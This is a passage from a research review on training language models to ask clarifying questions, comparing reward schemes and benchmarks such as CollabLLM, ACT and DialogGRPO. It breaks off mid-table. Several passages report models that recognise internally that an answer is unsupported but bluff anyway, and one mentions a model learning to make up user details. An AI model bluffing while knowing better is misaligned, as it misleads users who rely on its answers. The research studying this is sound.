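None of these figures measures how often models ask clarifying questions. Song and colleagues' checker accepted only "I don't know", so a model that asked where the numbers on the blackboard started would have failed. Kirichenko and colleagues count a request for the missing information as abstention, as do Fan and colleagues, but both groups count a flat refusal the same way. If a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and has only the dose per kilogram, AbstentionBench would give "How much does she weigh?" the same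 mark as "I can't answer that", although the question is far more useful.

### Clarifying questions before and after preference training

In a more direct comparison, Shaikh and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral, an open model, on emotional support conversations. One was trained only on example dialogues, and the other was also trained on preference labels.

| Share of messages | Examples only | After preference training |
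|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces a model's efforts to establish shared understanding, but their results for clarifying questions don't support this. The share of clarifying questions rose slightly, though by less than the margin of error. It could hardly have fallen, because the model asked almost none before preference training. The fall in follow-up questions is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

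Some models ask too much when the task presents asking as an option, as K2-Think V2 did in Ta and colleagues' benchmark. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model guided only by a prompt asked too many clarifying questions on AmbigQA. Further training that penalised questions made it answer directly more often and ask more selectively. Guessing therefore seems to be a default that instructions can override, although instructions alone don't teach a model when to ask.

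Models that guess may still detect the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer. The models Fan and colleagues tested often noticed early that a number was missing but kept working, and sometimes tried to guess what the user had meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can partly recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say when it isn't.

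Bottman and Oblomkov studied ten models that training had led to bluff on logic puzzles by answering that nearly every statement followed from the given facts. Before that training, they had fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity. Afterwards, the classifier still ranked statements that followed above those that didn't between 92% and 99% of the time. At least in these small models, training had changed the answers without removing the information needed to give better ones.

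### Preference labels may favour guesses for a different reason

Raters who compare two replies have no fixed answer to match them against, so they can prefer a good question to a bad guess. But they usually see only one turn. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) argues that this makes a question's value hard to judge and may lead raters to favour "complete but presumptuous answers". It proposes showing raters what the model does after the user replies.

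Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, state the problem formally. Let θ be the user's goal, *q* the request and U the value of what the model does. Training should maximise

E[U(θ, q, the whole conversation)]

over real users. Standard preference training instead maximises

E[U(θ, q, one reply)]

over the requests and goals that raters have in mind. It therefore ignores everything a question might lead to, and it also replaces users' wishes with raters' guesses about them.

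Even fair and attentive raters could teach a model to guess. Suppose 100 raters judge responses to the 60:40 request, 60 with the likelier reading in mind and 40 with the other. Each prefers a right answer to a clarifying question, and a clarifying question to a wrong answer. If the model guesses the likelier reading and is 90% accurate, 54 raters see a right answer and prefer the guess. The other 46 prefer the question. A majority vote therefore favours guessing, although asking would have given 90 of the 100 a right answer.

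With three equally likely readings, only 30 raters would see a right answer, and the clarifying question would win by 70 to 30. Preference labels can therefore reward asking where a stored answer never would, provided raters notice that the guess was wrong for them. A rater who didn't write the request may have no particular reading in mind, so a confident answer to any reading may look complete.

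Herlihy and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring in an experiment on film recommendations. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four conditions but might not mention all of them. If GPT-4 began with a question, the user had gained nothing after the first reply, so scoring only that reply would have ranked asking last. By the second reply, the user had better recommendations than when GPT-4 answered immediately, especially if the request had mentioned at most one condition.

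They also used a language model to classify 600 requests people sent to OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. More than 23% lacked something important. GPT-4 answered most requests directly, whether or not something important was missing. This fits the theory but doesn't show that preference training caused GPT-4 to answer this way.

Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that raters are biased towards complete answers. They cite earlier work showing that raters prefer longer replies than users do, but this is only indirect evidence about how they judge clarifying questions. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by showing raters pairs of replies, one a useful question and the other a plausible guess, and counting how often they choose the guess. They could also run the same pairs through a reward model.

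The comparisons between training stages give the conjecture little support. After preference training, Tülu generally abstained more, and the Mistral model asked no fewer clarifying questions. Raters may still prefer guesses in many cases, but preference training doesn't consistently make models less likely to withhold an answer.

### Other reasons why models rarely ask

Kuhn and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: models have seen few dialogues with clarifying questions. They don't test this conjecture, but it fits their results well, because neither model they used was trained with a verifiable reward. One had only learned to predict text, and the other had also trained on human-written examples. The explanation also fits the Mistral model, which asked questions in only 0.5% of its messages before any preference training.

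On this explanation, models rarely ask questions at first because they imitate text in which assistants rarely ask them. Reward-based training then does little to change this, because single-turn scoring gives no credit for a question and the model may not produce any questions to score. The imitation and reward explanations are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than either does alone.

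Developers may also leave ambiguous requests out of their training data, because questions with several defensible answers are hard to check automatically. Kuhn and colleagues note that standard question-answering datasets mostly contain well-defined questions with a unique answer, and Herlihy and colleagues suspect that preference data has a similar bias. If the training prompts are mostly unambiguous, it is usually correct to give a clarifying question a score of zero, and the harm comes only when the model carries the habit of answering without asking over to ambiguous requests.

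Adding ambiguous requests to the training data would make the problem worse if each one still had a single stored answer, because the model would learn to guess on the requests where it should ask.

Developers may also want their models to ask rarely. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, discourages trivial questions. A developer might choose example dialogues with few questions and tell raters to give unnecessary ones lower scores. The low rate of asking would then be partly intended, and outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of it was a side effect of the scoring. But a policy against unnecessary questions would hardly explain why models answer even "Help me work on this article" without asking what the user wants.

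### Changing the score without adding a turn

The simplest fix is to reward models for saying they can't answer. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then gave that reply to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8% with ordinary training. Its accuracy on a standard test of grade-school maths was 85%, compared with 90% with ordinary training. After the same training on unanswerable problems, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, said "I don't know" to only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

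Abstaining also carried over to factual questions without answers, where Qwen's abstention rate rose from 9% to 99%. But that test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well. Even with the change, clarifying questions earn zero on every problem.

Damani and colleagues instead reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, and earns

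R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that is right with probability *p* does best by stating q = p, which earns it p² on average. In the 60:40 example, a guess with 54% confidence earns about 0.29, while the same guess with 100% confidence earns 0.08.

This rewards the model for reporting its uncertainty accurately, but still not for asking. A reply that contains only a question gives no correct answer, so it can earn at most 0. A guess with accurately reported confidence has an expected score of p², which is higher than 0 whenever *p* is.

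Damani and colleagues tested the method on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with theirs. The model's accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Their reward made the model much better at estimating its chance of being right, but didn't supply the facts in the removed paragraphs.

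Users also can't tell from a confidence score what to do next. "Alexander Zverev, 54% confident" could reflect uncertainty about who won the men's tennis or about whether the user meant tennis. In the first case the user should check another source, and in the second they only need to say which sport they meant.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to give several answers at once and reward them for each correct one. On a similar test with missing paragraphs, with three answers per question, the model's score for including the correct answer rose from 0.17 to 0.27. Its first answer was right 19% of the time with either kind of training. A list helps users who can recognise the right answer, but others still have to choose between three possibilities.

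On a medical test where several diagnoses could be reasonable, the same method raised the average number of correct diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. A doctor might still want the longer list, but a patient who left out a symptom would probably benefit more from being asked about it.

Penalising wrong answers, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's maths experiment, can make a risky guess score lower than not answering. But a clarifying question and "I don't know" would still both score 0, so training would not favour the question. To change that, developers have to let the user reply and then score what the model does with the information.

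## Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Researchers reward useful clarifying questions with a future-turn reward, which gives each question the score of the final answer it leads to. They get that answer by continuing the conversation with a simulated user.

A good final answer doesn't prove that the question helped, since the model might have given the same answer without asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers tells the agent more about the user but can't affect the choice. They define the value of a question as

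g = Q − V

Q is the model's average score if it asks the question, and V is its average score if it carries on as it otherwise would.

Unlike the value of information for a model that reasons well, g can be negative. A model that ignores the reply gains nothing, and one that misunderstands it may do worse than if it hadn't asked. A future-turn reward therefore depends on when the model asks, what it asks and how well it uses the reply, and a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong.

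### One simulated user for each accepted answer

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi use real questions from Google searches that may have several accepted answers. They score each possible first reply as follows.

1. They create one simulated user for each accepted answer.
2. If the first reply is a clarifying question, each user responds to it according to the answer they want.
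3. The model gives each user a final answer, based on that user's response.
4. The question's score is the share of users who get exactly the answer they wanted.
5. A direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer.
6. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher.

One of their test questions asks when "the queen" became queen of England, and the accepted answers cover Victoria, Elizabeth II and Anne. The first row of the table shows what one of their models did. The other two rows are invented for comparison.

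| First reply | User who means Victoria | User who means Elizabeth II | User who means Anne | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which specific queen are you referring to?" | 20 June 1837 (right) | 6 February 1952 (right) | 8 March 1702 (wrong) | 2/3 |
| "Do you want the exact date?" | 6 February 1952 (wrong) | 6 February 1952 (right) | 6 February 1952 (wrong) | 1/3 |
| "6 February 1952" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1/3 |

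Asking which queen the user means ranks first. Asking about the exact date scores the same as answering directly, so it ranks last, and the model learns to avoid questions that don't change the answer.

The answer about Anne was marked wrong because the dataset lists 1 May 1707, the day England and Scotland became Great Britain. Anne had become queen of England in 1702, so the clarifying question lost credit because of an error in the data.

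Averaging over users also avoids the problem with majority votes, where a guess can win even though asking would give more people the right answer.

### Turning the ranking into training

Zhang, Knox and Choi first trained their models to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then took about 64,600 more Google questions, sampled six clarifying questions for each, and ranked the six by score. For a model that could also answer directly, they added one direct answer to the ranking. Each pair of differently ranked replies became a preference label.

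To train on these pairs, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training with a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible model under such a penalty satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

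Here r is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, π(y) is the probability that the model gives that reply, and π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy. The last term is the same for any two replies to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and developers don't need a separate reward model. The loss for a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l* is

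loss = −log σ( β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

When training starts, the model and the copy are identical, so the difference in brackets is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a useful clarifying question and halves that of a guess, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β = 0.1, the value Zhang, Knox and Choi used. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly cause the largest updates.

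DPO uses only the ranking of the two replies, so a question that satisfies all three users when the guess satisfies none gets the same label as a question that satisfies two users when the guess satisfies one.

### Better questions, and some hints

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the models on AmbigQA. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B and measure, out of 100, how well the answers given to all the users match the accepted answers.

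| Version | Questions with one answer | Questions with several | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, future answers matched | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The single-turn reward model was trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of replies, but using it to rank clarifying questions slightly lowered Llama 3's score, though it raised Llama 2's from 25.9 to 28.3. Ranking the questions by the answers they led to worked better for all three models tested, adding between 5 and 7 points to the score after imitation. These versions always ask a question, so the comparison tests the choice of question separately from the decision to ask. It is good evidence that looking ahead helps to pick better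 questions.

However, asking helped almost as much when a question had only one accepted answer. Llama 3 gained 11.7 points on those questions and 12.5 on the rest by asking instead of answering directly. Some single-answer questions may have a second reading that the annotators missed, but the examples suggest that asking also helped because the simulated user has the answer and can give part of it away in its replies.

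A version of Llama 2 trained this way was given the question of who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, and it responded with a question about which individual or organisation had won. The simulated user replied, "The individuals who won", and the model then named both winners. A model that answered directly had named only one. In another case, the simulated user wanted a film's release date and clarified that they meant "The one released in 2013." The researchers discarded replies that contained the exact answer, but they kept these two. Real users who want to know who won a prize can't give such hints, so the scores probably overstate how much the questions would help them.

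In these tests, one model wrote the clarifying questions and another used the replies. When Zhang, Knox and Choi merged the two into a single Llama 3 model, the score fell from 36.5 to 34.6.

### Learning when to ask

The last row of the table is the most relevant to ordinary use, because an assistant that questions every request would be tiresome. The version of Llama 3 in that row asked for clarification on about 57% of the questions and scored 29.1. Before preference training, it asked on about 40% and scored only 0.9 lower.

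Using the best always-asking version for a random 57% of questions and the direct-answering version for the rest would score about 31.5, which is higher than the version that could do both. A model that chose sensibly should do better still. The version that could do both therefore probably asked worse questions or gave worse answers than the specialised versions, and also gained little from choosing when to ask.

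Zhang, Knox and Choi separately tested Llama 2's choices about whether to ask or answer. They compared the model's own decisions with random ones and with those of a classifier trained on AmbigQA's human labels of which questions are ambiguous. In each case, the same model then wrote the clarifying question or answer.

| Who decides | Agreement with human labels | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.1% | 23.4 |
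| Future-turn training | 53.7% | 24.3 |
| Classifier | 59.0% | 23.9 |

The classifier agreed with the labels more often because it had learned to predict them. The future-turn method learns whether asking improves this particular model's answers. If a question has two readings and the model knows the answer to neither, the human label is "ambiguous", but asking and answering both score zero, and the method breaks the tie by answering directly. This disagreement with the label makes sense, since asking would only waste the user's time. The method can also favour asking about a clear question if the simulated user's reply contains a hint, which is a flaw.

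None of the three methods found the ambiguous questions reliably. About 60% of the test questions are ambiguous, so a model that always asked for clarification would have agreed with the labels slightly more often than the classifier did. The classifier was ahead with Gemma but slightly behind with Llama 3, while future-turn training gave better answers with all three models.

### Questions that make a good reply likelier

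Matching exact answers works for names and dates, but a request for a pasta recipe has no single right answer. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) measures how much more likely a good reply becomes after a conversation. It pairs everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented people, making 25,500 combinations. For each one, GPT-4 reads the person's description and writes an ideal reply. A Mistral 7B model, which can't see the description, then questions a simulated user playing that person.

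The score for a conversation *s* about request *t* is

log P₀(ideal reply | t, s)

where P₀ is the probability under the original Mistral model. If a question leads the user to mention being vegetarian, a vegetarian recipe becomes more likely and the score rises. For each combination, the method simulates ten conversations of up to three turns and keeps the one with the highest score. It fine-tunes the original model on the questions in that conversation and on a final reply that the model writes itself. The improved model then holds new conversations with a different set of people and requests, and the process repeats.

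After two rounds, the trained model's replies beat the original's 72% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates were lower with other simulated users, at 65% for one based on Mistral 7B and at most 62% for one based on Gemma 7B.

Andukuri and colleagues also tried training on the questions alone, but the model forgot how to answer and only kept asking questions. When they trained on GPT-4's ideal replies, the model learned to make up personal details, because those replies included details the user hadn't mentioned in the conversation. Its win rate dropped and then settled at about 50%, no better than the original model, even though its conversations scored slightly higher on the likelihood measure. A higher future-turn score can therefore accompany worse answers.

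In another test, the original model wrote the final answers using conversations that the trained model had held. Its win rate was 57% after two rounds of training and 50% after three. Better questions alone brought little benefit, and the 72% win rate depended mostly on training the model to use the replies to its questions. The experiment did not test when to ask, because the model always held a conversation before answering.

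The ideal replies also include details of doubtful relevance. One invented user, Zara, is an astrophysicist who exchanges letters with a stranger. Her ideal reply about interviews includes advice to prepare for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". Under this measure, a question about Zara's letters could look more useful than one about the job.

### Pairs of right and wrong choices

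In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) train models more directly to choose between asking and answering. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from as few as 50 conversations in which each turn has a label showing whether the assistant should ask or answer.

Many of the examples come from PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts. In one, a user asks, "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?" The table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018, so the assistant should ask which year. For a question like this, the preferred reply is a clarifying question, and the rejected reply, written by Google's Gemini Ultra, is a direct answer. Training then updates these pairs with the model's own attempts.

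1. The model writes a reply.
2. If it answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, its reply becomes the rejected one.
3. If it makes the right choice, the conversation continues, with a simulated user responding to any questions, until the model gives an answer.
4. If that answer is good enough, the model's conversation becomes the preferred example. Otherwise it becomes the rejected one.
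5. A DPO update makes the preferred example more likely and the rejected one less likely.

A model that asks for the year and then reads the wrong column is penalised for the whole exchange. The table gives two scores, each out of 100, for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on PACIFIC after training on 50 conversations. The first score gives equal weight to asking and answering, so a model can't do well by always answering.

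| Training | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Continuing the conversation added less than 1 point to the first score but 7.1 to the second. The model had already learned from the labels when to ask. It learned from the simulated conversations to ask better questions, to use the replies better, or both, but the two scores can't separate these effects.

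ACT's advantage shrinks with more data. With 250 conversations, imitation alone scored 86.9 for choosing and 56.7 for answers, while ACT scored 89.6 and 62.0.

On requests for database queries, Zephyr trained with ACT on 250 conversations chose correctly between asking and answering 99.9% of the time, but wrote a correct query after asking only 53.0% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten example conversations in its prompt and no extra training, chose correctly only 72.1% of the time but wrote a correct query after asking 75.2% of the time. A model can evidently be good at deciding whether to ask but poor at writing the query afterward, or the reverse.

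The 99.9% may also be partly due to the data. Chen and colleagues made the ambiguous database requests by systematically altering clear ones, which could make them easy to recognise, and training by imitation alone reached 99.8%. On Abg-CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, no version of Zephyr scored above 53.3 for choosing whether to ask. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the labels as objective, and that noisy labels could teach a model to ask unnecessarily.

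### Rewards estimated over simulated future turns

Most conversations have no labels for when to ask. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate a reward for any kind of reply by simulating what would happen next. For each possible reply, they simulate three continuations, each up to two turns long, and average

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score measures the result, for example whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Interactivity is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

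In one coding example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks what the user prefers. The code earned a higher reward for immediate helpfulness, but both replies scored zero on the task itself, because the code was wrong and the other reply contained none. When the scoring included the next two turns, the reply with questions scored much higher, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

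Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, using GPT-4o mini as the simulated user. The table compares their strongest overall version with the original model, both with and without a prompt that encourages questions.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
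| Hard maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement over the prompted model is 18.5%, but this is a relative gain on low scores. On maths, the gain is 4 points, or about eight more problems out of 200. The reported 46.3% increase in interactivity is less surprising, because the reward included interactivity.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the habit of asking carried over from coding by running their coding-trained model on Abg-CoQA. It asked for clarification on about 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, and on about 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the training made the model more selective overall. But if one in five questions were ambiguous, about two-thirds of the model's requests for clarification would still be unnecessary.

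In the CLEAT paper's comparison on a small Qwen model, training with ACT or CollabLLM did little to improve the model's recognition of requests that lacked information. The untrained model judged 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 66.1% after ACT and 67.9% after CollabLLM. The model reached 84.0% with CLEAT, which compares asking with not asking from the same point in a conversation.

### People writing with CollabLLM

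Wu and colleagues also had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person worked with the original Llama model, the version prompted to ask, or CollabLLM, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users gave their documents an average of 8.50 out of 10. About 57% rated their document between 9 and 10, compared with 39% of users of the original model.

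CollabLLM's users finished 10.4% faster than people with the original model and 15.6% faster than those with the prompted version, so people with the prompted version took about 6% longer than those with the original. One user of the prompted version complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Asking more questions didn't save time by itself, and the training seems to have produced questions that were worth answering.

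This is stronger evidence than a simulated conversation, but it comes from a task suited to clarifying questions. The participants had only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and only its author can supply many of the details in a personal statement. They also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study can't show how many people would have left when asked a question. It also doesn't separate the effect of clarifying questions from that of CollabLLM's suggestions, such as which part of a story to work on next.

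### Good decisions, wrong answers

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) examine what happens after a model correctly decides to ask. They trained two models to imitate PACIFIC conversations, without a reward based on future turns, and evaluated the decision whether to ask separately from the final answer.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous questions, before training | 0.3% | 5.3% |
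| Asked about ambiguous questions, after training | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| Right answer after correctly asking | 28.4% | 18.0% |
| Right answer after correctly answering directly | 38.0% | 35.7% |

Both models quickly learned when to ask, and they still answered about 99% of the clear questions directly. But after asking, they gave the right answer less than 30% of the time. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty now is using the user's reply.

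Their figures only partly support this. The simulated user replies "irrelevant" if the model's question differs in meaning from the one in the dataset, so some wrong answers followed a poor question rather than a misused reply. The models also often got clear questions wrong. Llama's accuracy was 28% after asking and only 38% on clear questions, so most of its errors could reflect difficulty with financial tables, which better clarification wouldn't fix. Qwen's gap was larger, about 18 points, so poor questions or misused replies probably matter more in its case.

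Later work suggests that training can improve these answers. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model of the same size on PACIFIC, with rewards for the final answer and separate rewards for asking. The model's answers after asking a question scored 0.77 out of 1. This isn't directly comparable with 18%, because the measure gives partial credit and the simulated user is different.

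When Li and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the model still scored 0.66 after asking, but it asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. The model it was trained from never asked on the same test, so the reward probably had few clarifying questions to reinforce early in training.

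## Rewarding individual questions in reinforcement learning

A score for the final answer measures whether a conversation went well, but not which question helped. Suppose a model asks a useful question, then a pointless one, and then answers correctly. Group-relative training compares the whole conversation with others that began with the same request, so both questions get the same credit, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) point out in *When to Ask, When to Answer*. A model can also ask the right question but then fail at the task, in which case the question earns nothing. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such conversations "honorable failures".

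Over enough conversations, training should separate useful questions from pointless ones, but this can take a long time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each question. A pointless question therefore lowers the score by only 0.1, while a lucky guess scores 2 points more than an unlucky one.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested this in a shopping game. A customer mentions an item, such as "that jacket", and the model sees a list of items the customer could mean. It can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price and position before naming an item. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate a program that knows the right item and asks the question that best narrows the list. They then trained it further with GRPO, using only the score for the whole conversation.

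One of the five GRPO runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more. The reward didn't favour this. With two items left, a guess earns 0 on average, while one more question and a right answer earn 0.9. (Results on a separate development set imply that one run never asked at all, but every run asked about all the ambiguous requests on the test set, so that figure may be an error.)

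How often a model asks questions can also swing widely during training. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small "chooser" to pick between a question and an answer that the model has written. In one short run, the chooser asked in none of the ambiguous situations after the third round of training. It asked in 84% of them after the fifth round and in none after the sixth. In another run, it briefly asked in 98.5% of the cases that needed no question. Longer training removed these swings.

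### DialogGRPO's map of possible questions

A fairer approach would compare questions the model could ask at the same point in the same conversation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues do this with DialogGRPO, a method that uses the training requests from VagueBench. They know what each vague request leaves out, so they can map possible conversations before training starts.

1. The first state contains whatever the vague request already says.
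2. GLM-5.1, a strong language model that can see the missing details, proposes several questions.
3. A simulated user answers each question, and a language model records which missing details the answer reveals.
4. Each question that reveals something leads to a new state. Questions that reveal nothing stay on the map as bad examples.
5. If two routes reveal the same details in a different order, they lead to the same state, which keeps the map small.
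6. A route ends when the user has revealed everything, when a language model judges that there is enough for a good answer, or when it reaches a maximum length.

The model is trained without access to the list of missing details. Training also doesn't require a simulated user, because the map already contains the replies.

Each question gets a score for what it reveals immediately and another for what it makes possible later:

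now = α × min(details revealed, cap)

later = average of (final answer score − λ × number of questions)

The average covers sampled continuations from the new state. The answer score falls if the answer omits something the user wanted or adds an unsupported assumption. The cap limits the reward for a single question that asks for everything. A question that reveals nothing gets the average "later" score at that state, minus λ.

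Take the earlier VagueBench request for "Palo Alto Japanese food". The table uses invented "later" scores, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

| Possible question | What it reveals | Now | Later | Total | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the occasion, and what's your budget?" | Business dinner, $120 each | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 | +0.81 |
| "Do you want restaurant recommendations?" | Yes | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
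| "Have you been to Palo Alto before?" | Nothing useful | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −1.41 |

The first question reveals more at first, but the second does better later, because knowing the budget is little use if the user wanted a recipe. Applying the GRPO formula to the three totals gives the relative score, A.

DialogGRPO then trains the model to imitate each question with weight exp(A/β). With β = 1, the weights are 2.25, 1.82 and 0.24, so the first question has about nine times as much influence as the third. The weights are never negative, so the model still learns to imitate the pointless question slightly.

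### What DialogGRPO improved

The table compares the original Qwen3.5-27B with two trained versions. One learned by imitating the best routes through the maps, and the other used the full method.

| | Original | Imitation | DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked: complete requests | 1.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Asked: intent-vague | 1.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Asked: fully vague | 2.0% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Answer score: complete requests | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
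| Answer score: intent-vague | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Answer score: fully vague | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

DialogGRPO distinguishes complete requests from vague ones far better than the prompts that Zhang, Bao and colleagues tried, but most of the improvement comes from imitation. Scoring individual questions raised the rate of asking on vague requests by about another 6 percentage points and raised answer scores by 0.04.

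Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute the low ask rate on complete requests to the comparison between questions, which they expect to discourage asking when every question would reveal little. Their formula doesn't seem to have that effect. If all the questions at a state score the same, each has a relative score of 0 and a weight of 1, so the model imitates them all. The model more likely learned to ask less often from examples that end in an answer, since imitation alone produced nearly the same ask rate.

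Asking questions doesn't explain all of the improvement in the answers. The score rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked anything, and by 0.15 on intent-vague ones, so the model evidently also learned to write answers that match the benchmark's lists more closely. Only the larger gain of 0.29 on fully vague requests is strong evidence that the questions helped.

Removing either part of the reward made the model worse. Without the "later" score, the answer score fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on intent-vague requests and from 0.67 to 0.60 on fully vague ones. Without the "now" score, the answer score fell to 0.60 on intent-vague requests and 0.66 on fully vague ones, and the number of details revealed per question fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and from 0.87 to 0.85, respectively.

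At 0.87 details per question, the model would need five or six questions to recover all the details missing from an average fully vague request. Many users would give up before then, but the benchmark allows up to ten turns and its simulated user never quits.

The habit carried over only partly to AmbigQA, where many questions look complete but have several answers. Qwen's ask rate on the ambiguous ones rose from 1.1% to 16.3%, and that of a Gemma3-27B model trained the same way rose from 1.1% to 34.4%. Judging from their scores, roughly two-thirds of their clarifying questions were about ambiguous requests, which make up about half of the test. Much of the shortfall on AmbigQA is probably because its ambiguity is harder to spot. A request like "Palo Alto Japanese food" obviously lacks detail, whereas a model may need to know that a film has two release dates to see that a question about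 it is ambiguous.

### Grading questions with a frozen copy

DialogGRPO needs a list of missing details for every training request. CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues tested on questions about company accounts, needs only the right answer and a label that marks the request as ambiguous or clear. It grades a clarifying question by how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, to predict the right answer:

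gain = log P(right answer | conversation) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

P is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to the answer. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3.

One user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", and the table has figures for both 2019 and 2018. If the model asks which period the user means, the user's reply, "as of December 31, 2019", identifies the right figure. Suppose this raises the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.8. The log probability then rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and the question receives a reward of 0.21. In Li and colleagues' example, a model guided only by a prompt asked for "more context" instead. The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028 instead of 73,260.

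The gain can't reward a question that the model never asks. If a group contains only one question, that question gets no extra reinforcement either, because the method compares gains within the group. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus at the end of each conversation.

| | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus favours asking when the model is unsure, because the model earns nothing extra for answering a clear request directly. If *p* is the probability that a request is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3(2*p* − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3*p*. Based on the bonus alone, asking is better whenever *p* is above one-third. If the model also earned 0.3 for not asking about clear requests, the threshold would be one-half.

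The final reward is the bonus plus a score for the answer, and it applies to everything the model wrote, while the gain applies only to the question that produced it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions from PACIFIC. In the last four rows, reinforcement learning follows imitation.

| Version | Answer score | Asked: ambiguous | Asked: clear |
|---|---|---|---|
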